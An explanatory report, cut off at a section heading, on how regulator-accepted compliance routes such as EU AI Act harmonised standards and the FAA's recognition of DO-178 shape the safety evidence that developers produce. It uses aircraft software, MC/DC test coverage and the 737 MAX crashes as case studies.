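# How officially accepted compliance routes shape the safety evidence AI developers produce

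## What an officially accepted compliance route is and how it steers evidence

An accepted route is a method that a regulator has said in advance it will accept for showing compliance with a law. Such routes arise where a law sets a safety goal but leaves the method open. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and many other products have relied on them for decades, and in 2024 the European Union included them in its Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), its main law on AI systems and models. A firm can nearly always prove compliance another way, but most don't try. As a result, the document describing the route, though not legally binding, often determines which tests a developer runs, which records it keeps, and what outsiders can learn about the safety of its product.

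### Requirement, route and evidence

It is easy to confuse the binding requirement, the accepted route, and the evidence a firm produces by following that route.

Aircraft software illustrates the difference between a binding requirement, an accepted compliance route and the evidence a manufacturer produces. The binding requirement is in the airworthiness regulations, which concern the safety of the aircraft and its systems and do not prescribe a way of writing code. The accepted route is in an advisory circular, a document in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes a method it will accept. The FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes an industry standard called DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. The evidence consists of the plans, requirements, test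 cases and test results that the manufacturer produces along the way. Officials who review a project judge this evidence largely against the route, although only the regulations are law.

The distinction between these layers matters because a firm can follow the route and still sell an unsafe product. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that breast implants and glucose monitors with serious defects carried the CE mark, the label by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law. A firm can also meet the requirement without following the route, which raises the question of who must prove that it has done so.

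### The legal forms and the burden of proof

Accepted routes come in several legal forms. The table compares the five that matter most for AI.

| Form | Who writes it | Legal benefit of following it | Who must prove what if a firm departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory circular | The FAA, often by recognising an industry standard | The FAA has already agreed to the method; there is no formal presumption | The firm must show the FAA that its alternative gives equivalent assurance |
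| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the European Commission's request | Presumption of conformity, once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard | The firm must prove that its own method meets the law's requirements |
| Common specification | The European Commission itself | The same presumption | The firm must justify its solution as at least equivalent |
| Code of practice under the AI Act | Experts whose work the Commission organises, and whose text it then endorses | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption | The firm must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance |
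| Safe harbour | A legislature, usually by naming an outside standard or practice | A legal defence, or reduced liability | The firm loses the defence, but the regulator or claimant must still prove the breach |

The presumption of conformity is the strongest of these benefits. It is a rebuttable legal assumption that shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, as the European Commission explains in its guidance on AI standards. It takes effect only when the Commission has the standard cited in the Official Journal, which may happen months or years after publication. Adoption by a European standards body is not enough, and Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that such a body could in theory adopt a text that was blank or plain wrong. Without that citation, a provider may still use the standard as evidence but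 has to argue for itself that the contents match the law.

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may adopt common specifications as a fallback when the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, dealt too weakly with fundamental rights or failed to deliver what it asked for. It may do so only if no suitable standard has been cited in the Official Journal or is expected to be within a reasonable period. Once such a standard is cited, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specification. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary for model providers, and following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

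A provider that does not follow a common specification has to reach a level "at least equivalent" to it. Aviation regulators in Europe and the US apply a similar test. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the FAA circular, lets an applicant use an alternative means of compliance if the alternative meets the regulations, gives software safety equivalent to the accepted route, and has EASA's approval for the particular product. The FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011), written for the previous edition of the standard, is more detailed. It says the applicant should describe the intent of each objective it wants to replace, explain how the alternative meets that intent, and support the claim with research findings, industry practice or other evidence.

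The accepted route is also the standard for judging alternatives. This helps guard against firms choosing a method because it is easier to satisfy, but it makes it harder to propose a method that is better because it works differently. Its sponsor has to translate the results into the categories of the method it would replace. A safe harbour is less demanding in this respect, because a firm outside it gives up legal protection but is not presumed to have broken the law.

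### What a route can fix

Routes differ in how much they prescribe. Some prescribe a process, and others a type of test, a pass mark, or the form of the argument that a firm has to make. A single standard can prescribe several of these.

A route that prescribes a process requires a firm to look for hazards, act on them and keep records, but does not dictate what it finds. Legal scholars call the broader approach management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, define it as directing organisations to plan towards public goals while leaving them flexibility in how they get there. In food safety, for example, each plant writes a plan for its own hazards, because no regulator could write one rule to suit every plant. For AI, *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) proposes that firms document what a system is for, identify how it could fail or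 do harm, and perhaps carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Fixing the type of test is more demanding, and the required test can miss important risks. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes two cases. American regulators first tested air bags with crash dummies the size of an average adult man. Manufacturers met the standard, but the air bags turned out to add to the danger for children and smaller adults. Medicine bottles that passed a child-resistance test were so hard to open that frustrated adults left them open, which raised the risk of poisoning. In both cases the regulator eventually wrote a better test, but until then a firm could produce flawless test results that didn't show whether its product was safe.

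A pass mark is a number or level that a product must reach. Gornet and Maxwell think that AI standards should mostly avoid pass marks where fundamental rights are concerned. They argue that an AI system's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and on the situation, so a result in one setting is a poor guide to another. They also object on legal grounds that a maximum score for unfairness would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and a firm that met it could call its system fair enough and make no further improvements. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, reach a similar view on engineering grounds. An error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so they want general AI standards to define processes, families of tests and the structure of the evidence, and sector-specific documents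 to add the thresholds.

Of the things a compliance route can specify, the form of the argument is the least familiar. An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a top claim, such as that a hospital may safely use a certain program to rank emergency patients. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones: the program rarely ranks a dying patient low, nurses notice and override it when it does, and performance holds up when the mix of patients changes. The developer then supports each smaller claim with tests or records, explains how they support it, and describes the risk that remains. Bisconti and Galisai favour assurance cases for AI because engineers cannot yet explain the inner workings of many models well enough to prove safety, so developers have to build the argument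 from empirical tests and statistics. They want the developer to update the case whenever it retrains the model or the operating conditions change. They also concede that assurance cases need a shared template and vocabulary before an assessor can challenge the logic, and that these will take time to build.

A required process stays useful longer than a required test with a pass mark, because "identify the hazards" remains good advice when the hazards change. But the test gives comparable results, whereas two firms can both follow the required process and produce results that nobody can compare. A rule's label is also a poor guide to how much freedom it leaves. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises a 2002 workshop of regulators and researchers, who noted that a broad safety goal for nuclear plants may come with modelling rules so strict that they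 remove most of the flexibility.

### How a voluntary route becomes the usual one

Accepted routes steer firms first through legal risk. A firm that follows one starts with a presumption of conformity, or at least with a method the regulator has already agreed to, while any other firm has to prove that its approach complies. Gornet and Maxwell quote Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who in 2023 called leaving the accepted route a commercial risk so large that no manufacturer would take it. The AI Act also lets providers of certain high-risk systems skip assessment by an outside body if they apply harmonised standards. The same incentive may weaken the Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a system under a regulator's supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, suspects that developers will find them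 unattractive, in part because a firm leaves the sandbox without a presumption of conformity.

Assessors then get used to one kind of evidence. Bisconti and Galisai expect a common structure to shorten assessments and make different assessors more consistent, which also gives assessors a reason to prefer the familiar structure. Participants at the 2002 workshop heard that inspectors used to checklists find it hard to move to judging whether a facility's approach works. The FAA advises applicants proposing an alternative to contact it early, reach agreement before starting, and expect it to bring in technical specialists where needed. A late proposal may lengthen the project. The FAA also warns that other countries' authorities may reject an alternative it has accepted, which is a serious problem for anyone selling aircraft abroad.

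Companies that make testing software build it for the method most buyers use, and their products make that method cheaper for later buyers. Bisconti and Galisai list the reuse of tools and laboratory expertise as an advantage of common test methods. It is harder to say how strongly such tools keep firms using an old method, as opposed to making a good one cheaper.

Customers can make a voluntary compliance route mandatory in practice without any regulator's help. Fra.bo, an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings, lost its certificate from DVGW, a private German body. German buyers could legally choose uncertified fittings, but the Court of Justice observed in 2012 that almost all of them bought certified ones. It held that EU rules on the free movement of goods applied to the private certifier. Gornet and Maxwell cite the case to show that harmonised standards can become mandatory in practice.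 No harmonised standard covered those fittings, however. German law instead presumed that products with DVGW's certificate complied, though the commercial mechanism is the same.

A firm that wants to depart from harmonised standards may find no ready-made alternative. Gornet and Maxwell report the Advocate General's opinion that Europe's standards bodies are too busy with harmonised standards to write competing ones, and that private organisations have no financial reason to try.

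### A worked example

The following figures are invented for illustration. A firm can show compliance by the accepted route for €2m. A better method, one that would reveal more about the product's dangers, costs only €1.5m. But there is a 20 per cent chance that the regulator will reject it, and rejection would cost the firm €10m in delay and repeated work. The expected cost of the better method is

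€1.5m + (0.20 × €10m) = €3.5m.

The firm takes the weaker method, although the stronger one is cheaper to carry out.

On these numbers, the better method has a lower expected cost only if the chance of rejection is below 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of €10m is the €0.5m that it saves. Very few novel methods are that certain to be accepted. The regulator can reduce the expected cost without lowering its standards by giving its answer sooner. Suppose the firm could learn of a rejection at the planning stage, after spending €0.2m, and then use the accepted route. Four times in five it would pay €1.5m, and one time in five €2.2m. The expected cost would be €1.64m, less than the €2m for the accepted route alone, even with the same 20 per cent chance of rejection. The early agreement that the FAA asks for is valuable for this reason.

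The firm could also run the accepted method for the regulator and the better one for its own engineers. This would cost €3.5m, the same as the gamble, but without the risk. Whether the firm does so depends on what it gains from knowing more about its product, which these figures don't include. The accepted route need not displace the better method if avoiding an accident, a recall or a lawsuit is worth more than €1.5m to the firm, but it probably will if the harm would fall mainly on other people.

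### The case that accepted routes freeze methods

Ossification of a compliance route means that people keep using an early method because it is officially accepted, even after better ones exist. The term comes from American administrative law, where it described a problem with regulators. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued that added procedures, analysis and outside review had made federal rules so laborious to write that agencies were looking for ways around the process. He restated the argument to a Senate subcommittee in *Justice Denied* (2013). After all the work of making a rule, an agency has every reason to leave it alone. Experiments become risky because any later change will be difficult and perhaps impossible. McGarity gave the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which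 is legally required to re-examine its national air-quality standards every five years but has rarely finished a review unless a lawsuit forced it to.

The argument applies to some accepted routes more than others. McGarity complained that agencies avoid rulemaking by issuing guidance documents and technical manuals, and an advisory circular is a document of that kind. If rules ossify because they are hard to revise, a circular should be easier to keep current. A harmonised standard requires a request from the European Commission, drafting by committee, votes in the national standards bodies, a review by the Commission and then citation. By McGarity's logic, harmonised standards should therefore be more prone to ossify than circulars, and the AI Act relies on them for high-risk systems.

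Researchers disagree about how far the ossification thesis holds. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, observed that prominent scholars had embraced it without serious empirical testing, and tested it on federal rules from 1950 to 1990. McGarity acknowledged their work as one of several studies that found less ossification than he had claimed. He replied that such studies include hundreds of minor rules, which he conceded get through well enough, and he limited his own claim to high-stakes rules. Wagner, West, McGarity and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Rulemaking*, later examined 462 revisions of 183 rules at three agencies and found that, contrary to conventional wisdom, agencies have a variety of incentives to revise. It seems that regulators can and do update their rules, and that they are slowest where the most money is at stake.

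All of that concerns regulators, but for methods to ossify, firms must also keep using them when better ones are available. Gornet and Maxwell are the better source on this half of the argument. They argue that alternatives to a harmonised standard cost more and take longer, so manufacturers who want to remain competitive have little choice but to follow it. They cite court judgments, an Advocate General's opinion and legal commentary, but they don't count the firms that tried an alternative or report what happened to them. The incentive they describe is clear, but it is unclear how strong it is.

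### The case that accepted routes improve evidence

The opposing view is that an accepted route makes basic evidence cheaper to produce and easier to compare. Without one, Bisconti and Galisai write of the AI Act, every provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and every assessor would have to work through evidence unlike anything in the previous file. Large firms could afford this, but smaller ones might not, and participants at the 2002 workshop heard that some firms would rather be told what to do than pay to find out. With an accepted route, money and staff that would have gone into defending an unusual method can go into developing a better one.

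Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed designs or uniform tests, and that regulators should require firms to manage risk continuously. They cite evidence from other fields that such duties can work. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories plan for prevention, and foodborne illness declined after food producers had to adopt hazard plans. These results are encouraging evidence that required planning can reduce harm, but they do not show whether firms adopted better methods of measurement than a prescribed test would have given them.

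Coglianese, also a supporter with reservations, warned in a 2017 essay of "teaching to the test", where a firm satisfies the letter of a standard in whatever way suits it best, and of outright fraud, as when Volkswagen evaded American emissions limits for seven years. Coglianese and Crum want an accepted route to specify the management process and little else. Bisconti and Galisai want it to specify more, including test protocols that outside laboratories can repeat, because evidence that each firm designs for itself is hard to compare. People who agree that accepted routes are useful can therefore disagree about how much a route should specify, which determines how quickly it goes out of date.

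There is too little general evidence to settle whether regulating by goals, through performance standards, works better than regulating by prescribed methods. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead asked their workshop participants, searched the literature and wrote to an international mailing list for systematic studies comparing the two, and found none. Fourteen years later, Coglianese still called the supposed superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical, even conjectural".

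The remaining evidence is the record of particular industries. An old method in wide use demonstrates ossification only if a better one existed and firms passed it over because of the route, not because of its price or difficulty. Some firms would have run no serious test at all without a route. More telling signs are how often firms propose alternatives and how regulators respond, how long the official text takes to include a proven method, and whether firms voluntarily run better tests alongside the required ones.

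## Aircraft software: one accepted standard for four decades

Makers of airliners and their equipment have certified software under some edition of the same standard, DO-178, since 1982. Software engineering has changed a great deal since then, and the dates on the official documents show how quickly the accepted route caught up. Airborne software also has a very good safety record, which anyone arguing that the route holds back better evidence must take into account.

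### From DO-178 to DO-178C

RTCA, an American organisation whose committees write technical standards for aviation, issued DO-178 in January 1982. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published an equivalent text as ED-12. Revisions followed in 1985 (DO-178A), in December 1992 (DO-178B) and in December 2011 (DO-178C).

Each edition became an accepted route when the regulators recognised it. The FAA recognised DO-178B within six weeks of publication and DO-178C after 19 months, in *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013). The current circular, AC 20-115D, dates from July 2017, and the FAA still lists it as active. In Europe, EASA consulted on recognising DO-178C in autumn 2012 and received 122 comments. It published its current text in October 2017 after two years of joint work with the FAA (Aviation Today, 2017).

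The two authorities keep their texts as close as they can, so a manufacturer can prepare one package of evidence for both, which saves a lot of money. The FAA warns that anyone who uses the circular "must follow it in all applicable respects".

### Levels, objectives and traceability

Before considering the software, engineers list the functions of each aircraft system, such as moving the rudder or pumping fuel between tanks, and ask what would happen if each function stopped, went wrong or started when it shouldn't. The severity of the consequences determines the software level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. An objective is a result the developer must demonstrate, for example that the code complies with the detailed requirements. The figures below are for DO-178B and come from *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011).

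| Level | Effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to cope reliably | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major: significant loss of margin or extra workload | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of margin or extra workload | No figure | 28 |
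| E | None | No figure | None |

DO-178C has 71 objectives, according to Lynx, a software supplier.

The one-in-a-billion figure has a simple derivation, which Rushby repeats. Take a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. Suppose each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in 10 ways, making 100 ways in all. If none of these failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, each one must have a rate of about

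1 ÷ (10,000,000 × 100) = 1 in a billion per hour.

A billion hours is more than 110,000 years, so no manufacturer could run the software long enough to show that failures are this rare. DO-178 therefore relies on evidence about how carefully people specified, wrote and checked the software.

Traceability connects the pieces of this evidence. Suppose a pump must stop when a fuel tank is full. The developer links that requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to the lines of code that implement them and the tests that check them. A reviewer can follow the links forwards to check that the developer implemented and tested the requirement, or backwards to find code with no link to a requirement. Such code is suspect because nobody has said what it is for.

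The standard also requires independence for some objectives, meaning that someone outside the development team does the checking. More objectives require it at higher levels. The FAA doesn't have the staff to examine everything itself, so it relies heavily on designated engineering representatives. The FAA approves these representatives, but manufacturers often employ them. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest, but reports the argument that insiders know their own systems better than an outside reviewer would.

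### Modified condition/decision coverage

The best-known and most disputed objective applies only to Level A. It concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the program's logic.

A condition is a single true-or-false statement, such as "the wheels are down". A decision is the whole expression that determines what the program does next, and it may combine several conditions. Statement coverage, which Level C requires, means the tests run every line at least once. Decision coverage, which Level B requires, means every decision comes out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires every condition to take both values, and the tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the others stay fixed.

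Take the decision "(A and B) or C". Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes in each pair.

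A weaker criterion requires only that every condition and every decision take both values. Two tests would satisfy it, one with everything true and one with everything false. But if the programmer had typed "or" where "and" belonged, both tests would still give the right answer, while Test 2 would expose the mistake. MC/DC also needs fewer tests than checking every combination, and the difference grows quickly as conditions are added. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC usually needs 11 tests, while checking every combination takes 1,024.

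The developer is supposed to write tests from the requirements, run them, and only then measure how much of the code they covered. A gap in coverage may mean that someone forgot a test, that the requirements leave out something the code does, or that the code contains a branch the program can never reach. Rushby concludes that MC/DC serves at least three purposes: thorough testing, detailed requirements and the removal of dead code. In an earlier talk, *Scientific Certification*, he passed on the suggestion that the real benefit is detailed requirements. A firm that proposes an alternative has to show that it serves the same purpose as the original objective, which is difficult because DO-178B did not state the purpose of most objectives.

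Programmers can also make the criterion easier to meet by writing the code differently. Suppose a programmer splits the example into two steps, first computing X = (A and B) and then "X or C". Each step now counts as a separate decision, and three tests are enough for both: A and B true with C false; only A true; and A false with B and C true. A is false only in the last test, where C makes the final answer true whatever X is. A faulty program that ignored A would therefore give the right answer in all three tests, although test 2 in the table would have caught it.

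### What experiments show about MC/DC

Manufacturers complained for years that MC/DC was expensive and found few errors, but they published no data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tried it on the program of about 6,000 lines that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. They first tested the program against its specification in a simulator, which exposed several errors. Then they measured coverage and wrote more tests to fill the gaps.

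The gaps were mostly in error-handling code, which ordinary tests seldom trigger. One of the new tests showed that a bad magnetometer reading could crash the program. The coverage analysis also exposed a mistake involving the satellite's four solar paddles. An early version of the code recorded the position of all four as a single 0 or 1. The programmers later gave each paddle its own digit but did not update every part of the program, so with all four paddles open, the software used figures for a satellite with its paddles closed. The effect was too small to notice in the earlier tests.

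Coverage work took about 40 per cent of total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that it was worth the time and that a weaker criterion would not have been enough. Their study gives good evidence, from one program, for measuring coverage after testing against the specification, but much less for using MC/DC in particular. The one problem that only MC/DC exposed would have done no damage, and decision coverage would also have exposed the paddle error, though they regarded that as luck. Only 11 per cent of the program's decisions combined several conditions, and for the rest MC/DC and decision coverage are the same.

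Since then, tools have appeared that automatically generate tests to reach a coverage target. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues examined how well such tests find faults. They took four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a drug infusion pump, and made up to 250 faulty versions of each, with one small error per version. They compared tests that a tool had generated to reach MC/DC with random tests of the same total length. The table gives the median percentage of faults found when the tester checks only the program's outputs, which is the usual practice. The last two columns repeat the comparison for observable MC/DC, a stricter criterion under which the effect of each condition must also reach an output.

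| System | Tests for MC/DC | Random, same length | Tests for observable MC/DC | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 90.1 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 97.5 | 77.4 |
| Cockpit display 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Cockpit display 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 2.0 |
| Drug pump, control | 31.6 | 11.3 | 43.3 | 12.1 |
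| Drug pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 58.3 | 15.4 |

On all four avionics systems, tests that met the official criterion found fewer faults than random tests did. To meet the criterion, the tool generated short tests that set a few inputs and left the rest at zero. These tests exercised each condition, but the effect often never reached an output, as in the split example above. Random tests did badly on the other three systems because much of the behaviour there starts only after a specific sequence of events, which random inputs rarely produce.

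The drug pump also contained real faults made by its developers. In the control part, only 1.8 per cent of the MC/DC tests failed and so exposed a problem, compared with 27.3 per cent of the random tests. For the alarms, the two kinds of test did about equally well. Many of the faults were omissions. In one, a patient who stopped and restarted the pump mid-dose could immediately request another dose, because nobody had written the code to prevent it. Coverage measures can't reveal such omissions because there is no code to cover.

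DO-178 expects tests to come from the requirements, so these results don't show that the standard is wrong. Gay and colleagues also tried something closer to that approach, using MC/DC to select tests from a large pool of random ones. The selected tests found 2 to 7 per cent more faults than unselected ones on three of the avionics systems, with no clear difference on the fourth. MC/DC seems to be a useful check on tests written for another reason, but a poor target for writing tests. Gay and colleagues think some developers will inevitably use it as a target anyway, because the tools make that easy. Two firms could then both report full coverage but have very different chances of having found a dangerous fault.

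### A good record that nobody can fully explain

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. Daniels made much the same observation in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Both found this record impressive and said that nobody knew why the standard worked so well.

Rushby suggested several causes besides the standard. Few companies make aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Investigators examine every accident, and committees write the lessons into later standards. Designs change slowly. He worried that some of these factors were weakening as manufacturers outsourced more of their software to firms without that culture.

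He also offers a rough calculation of how much the standard contributes. The chance that software fails is at most

(the chance that it contains a dangerous flaw) × (the chance that such a flaw causes a failure).

Aircraft certification in effect sets the second term to 1, so the standard alone must account for the low failure rate. If Level A software really failed less than once in a billion hours, DO-178B would have to leave a dangerous flaw in only about one program in a billion. Rushby doesn't believe this, and judging by known incidents, he puts the real failure rate at perhaps one in 10 million hours, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft at great length, which might plausibly bring the second term down to one in a thousand. DO-178B would then only have to limit dangerous flaws to about one program in 10,000. The inputs are guesses, as he more or less admits, but the argument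 shows how aircraft software could have a superb safety record even if DO-178B is only a good standard.

Daniels has some sympathy with the view that regulators should leave a successful route alone because its record matters more than the explanation for it. If nobody knows which objectives matter, a regulator that drops some to save money might drop the one that prevents an accident. This is a reasonable argument for caution about removing objectives, but it gives no reason to think that every objective is worth its cost. Daniels cites an analysis of software for a military transport aircraft that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code, and proposes an experiment. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D. A second would take the same program to Level C, then B, then A, and compare the number of defects found with the effort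 required at each step.

Outsiders can't do this with real aircraft software because the companies don't publish their data. After forty years of the same route, there is a lot of evidence about individual products but very little about the route itself. Regulators see the evidence for one project at a time, and researchers learn mainly from public reports on incidents.

### The 737 MAX and requirements that were wrong

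Rushby found that essentially all failures of flight software came from flawed requirements, and none from programming errors. Daniels gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw while its software did what the requirements specified. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 made violent movements that nobody had commanded, because its software accepted data from a sensor that had already failed. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* blames testers for not considering every possible input.

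The most serious case of this kind is the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A new software function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds.

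The software did what its requirements specified. In simplified form, MCAS acted if the measured angle was too high, the flaps were up, and the autopilot was off. Four tests would satisfy MC/DC for that decision, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false in each. The program could pass all four, but they would not check whether the measured angle was correct or what a crew would do if it wasn't.

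So the accidents show that a design can be lethal even with complete evidence that the software meets its requirements. They don't show that MC/DC or the rest of DO-178 failed at its task of making sure that code matches its requirements. They don't show that the standard works either, since finding no coding error in one function is weak evidence of how many errors it prevents. The decisive mistakes came earlier, in the safety assessment of the aircraft, for which the industry has separate guidelines. A mistake there can also affect the software evidence, because the severity rating determines the software level and therefore how much the developer has to demonstrate.

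The problem lay partly in the standard, though, which gave manufacturers detailed instructions for checking code but much less help with deciding what the code should do. Years before the crashes, Rushby had identified the step from system requirements to software requirements as the weak point. He proposed using automated mathematical analysis to search the requirements for unsafe cases, and adding a simple, separate monitor that checks the aircraft's safety conditions in flight and cuts off a system that violates them. When Boeing eventually redesigned MCAS, it changed the requirements so that the system compares both sensors and acts only once per event.

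### How long the standard took to admit new methods

Three methods that matured after 1992 did not fit DO-178B well. Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a program, or a model of it, has a property in every case, whereas a test shows it in only one. In model-based development, engineers describe the system's behaviour in a precise graphical language, and a tool turns the description into code. Object-oriented programming organises code into reusable units, and coverage is harder to measure because the choice of which code to run may not be made until the program is running.

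DO-178B did not forbid any of these, and it mentioned formal methods as a possible alternative. Manufacturers had used formal methods on some aircraft, but Rushby explains that it was difficult to get certification credit for them. Much of the standard's language on verification referred specifically to tests, so a firm that had proved a property mathematically might still have to pay for the tests.

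A committee worked on the remedy from March 2005 to December 2011. The FAA recognised the result more than eight years after the work began and more than twenty years after DO-178B. The new edition left the core largely unchanged and added a supplement for each method, along with a document on software tools. Under the formal methods supplement, a proof can earn credit only if the mathematical model is conservative and the analysis is sound, meaning that the analysis may raise false alarms but must not miss an error. In model-based work, the FAA asks developers who rely on simulation to explain, for each objective, how the simulation does the job of the reviews it replaces.

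The charge of ossification seems fair for formal methods, because twenty years is a long time in software. Some firms knew how to use a promising method, but the wording of the accepted route removed much of their reason to use it. The delay was not total, since firms did use the method without full credit. Rushby also thinks the slow process mostly suited the industry, because new generations of aircraft appear only every 10 or 20 years. He thinks the parts of the standard about requirements aged well, but those about programming and testing did not.

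Under the 2017 circular, a company that already had a DO-178B process may also keep using it for entirely new software, with no end date. The process must have no known deficiencies and must not have changed significantly, and the company must have used it before on a certified product at the same level or higher. A company that makes a big improvement to its process may therefore have to move to the newer DO-178C, which gives a cautious manager a reason to leave the process as it is.

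DO-178 does not explain every old practice in the industry. The analysis of military transport software that Daniels cites also found that C was the worst programming language for safety-critical work, with consistently high rates of anomalies, and that SPARK was the best. Companies still used C and similar languages widely. They were free to choose their language under DO-178, so something else must explain the choice, perhaps the supply of programmers and tools. Observable MC/DC did very well in the experiments, but it does not yet count as a proven method that regulators have ignored. Gay and colleagues recommend it, but they say that such tests are costly and difficult to generate, and that someone must show they are worth it before they could replace MC/DC.

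The next change may cover software not written for aircraft. The FAA (2025) listed a potential revision, AC 20-115E, linked to a new RTCA document on commercial off-the-shelf software, open-source software and using a product's service history as evidence.

### A more general alternative

Supplements solve the problem one method at a time. Since the middle of the 2010s, the FAA and NASA have supported work on something broader, a short list of properties that any acceptable system should have, however its makers choose to demonstrate them. An international group presented a first version at a public workshop in Texas in September 2016, and NASA published the result as Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. There are three overarching properties:

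- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete, measured against what the people concerned need, including what safety requires.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description specifies, in all the conditions that engineers can foresee.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Most of DO-178 concerns the second property. The first would make a developer argue that the requirements themselves are right, and the accidents came from errors in the requirements. Even so, it might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the group took the aircraft's safety assessment as given, and that assessment included Boeing's assumption about pilots.

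A firm using this approach argues that its product has the three properties and supports the argument with whatever evidence fits, much as in an assurance case. The group first tried to write criteria for assessors to judge whether a product had the properties, but trials in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, so the group published the properties without criteria. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) later provided guidance on writing and assessing the arguments. The lack of agreed criteria gives developers more freedom but makes the regulator's response harder to predict.

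In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway reply to critics who find the properties too abstract to be practical. They list fourteen case studies, including a system that keeps drones inside a permitted area, an autopilot and several tools that generate code. In one, researchers examined a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. They established innocuity but could not fully establish intent or correctness, because they could not show that the training data represented real conditions. This result is useful because the developer can see exactly which part of the argument is missing. Daw and Holloway conclude that projects are using the properties successfully. But most of their examples explore how the properties could support an approval, which is much weaker evidence than a manufacturer relying on them to get a new airliner approved. The FAA's circular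 still recognises only DO-178C and its companion documents.

A second project is closer to existing practice. In 2019 the FAA and EASA set up a task force to decide how they would judge standards from other industries, after hearing complaints that current standards were prescriptive and burdensome. EASA and FAA's *Abstraction Layer* (2023) contains twenty criteria for judging them. The task force wrote these by asking what each activity in DO-178C and its counterpart for electronic hardware achieves, and why anyone should do it. This supplies much of the explanation of the objectives' purpose that Rushby had found missing. Other standards are still measured against DO-178C, though, because the criteria come largely from it. The task force tried the criteria on one public standard and refined a few of them as a result. It left out machine learning, where engineers cannot trace behaviour learned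 from data back to a written requirement line by line.

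## Small aeroplanes: replacing detailed rules with accepted industry standards

The overarching properties would set a few goals and let each manufacturer choose how to prove that it has met them. The FAA has already made a similar change for small aeroplanes, in the regulations themselves. Part 23 covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds (about 8.6 tonnes) or less. Until August 2017 it prescribed many design details. It now sets safety objectives, and each applicant proposes a means of compliance, usually an industry standard, and needs the FAA to accept it.

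### Why the FAA rewrote Part 23

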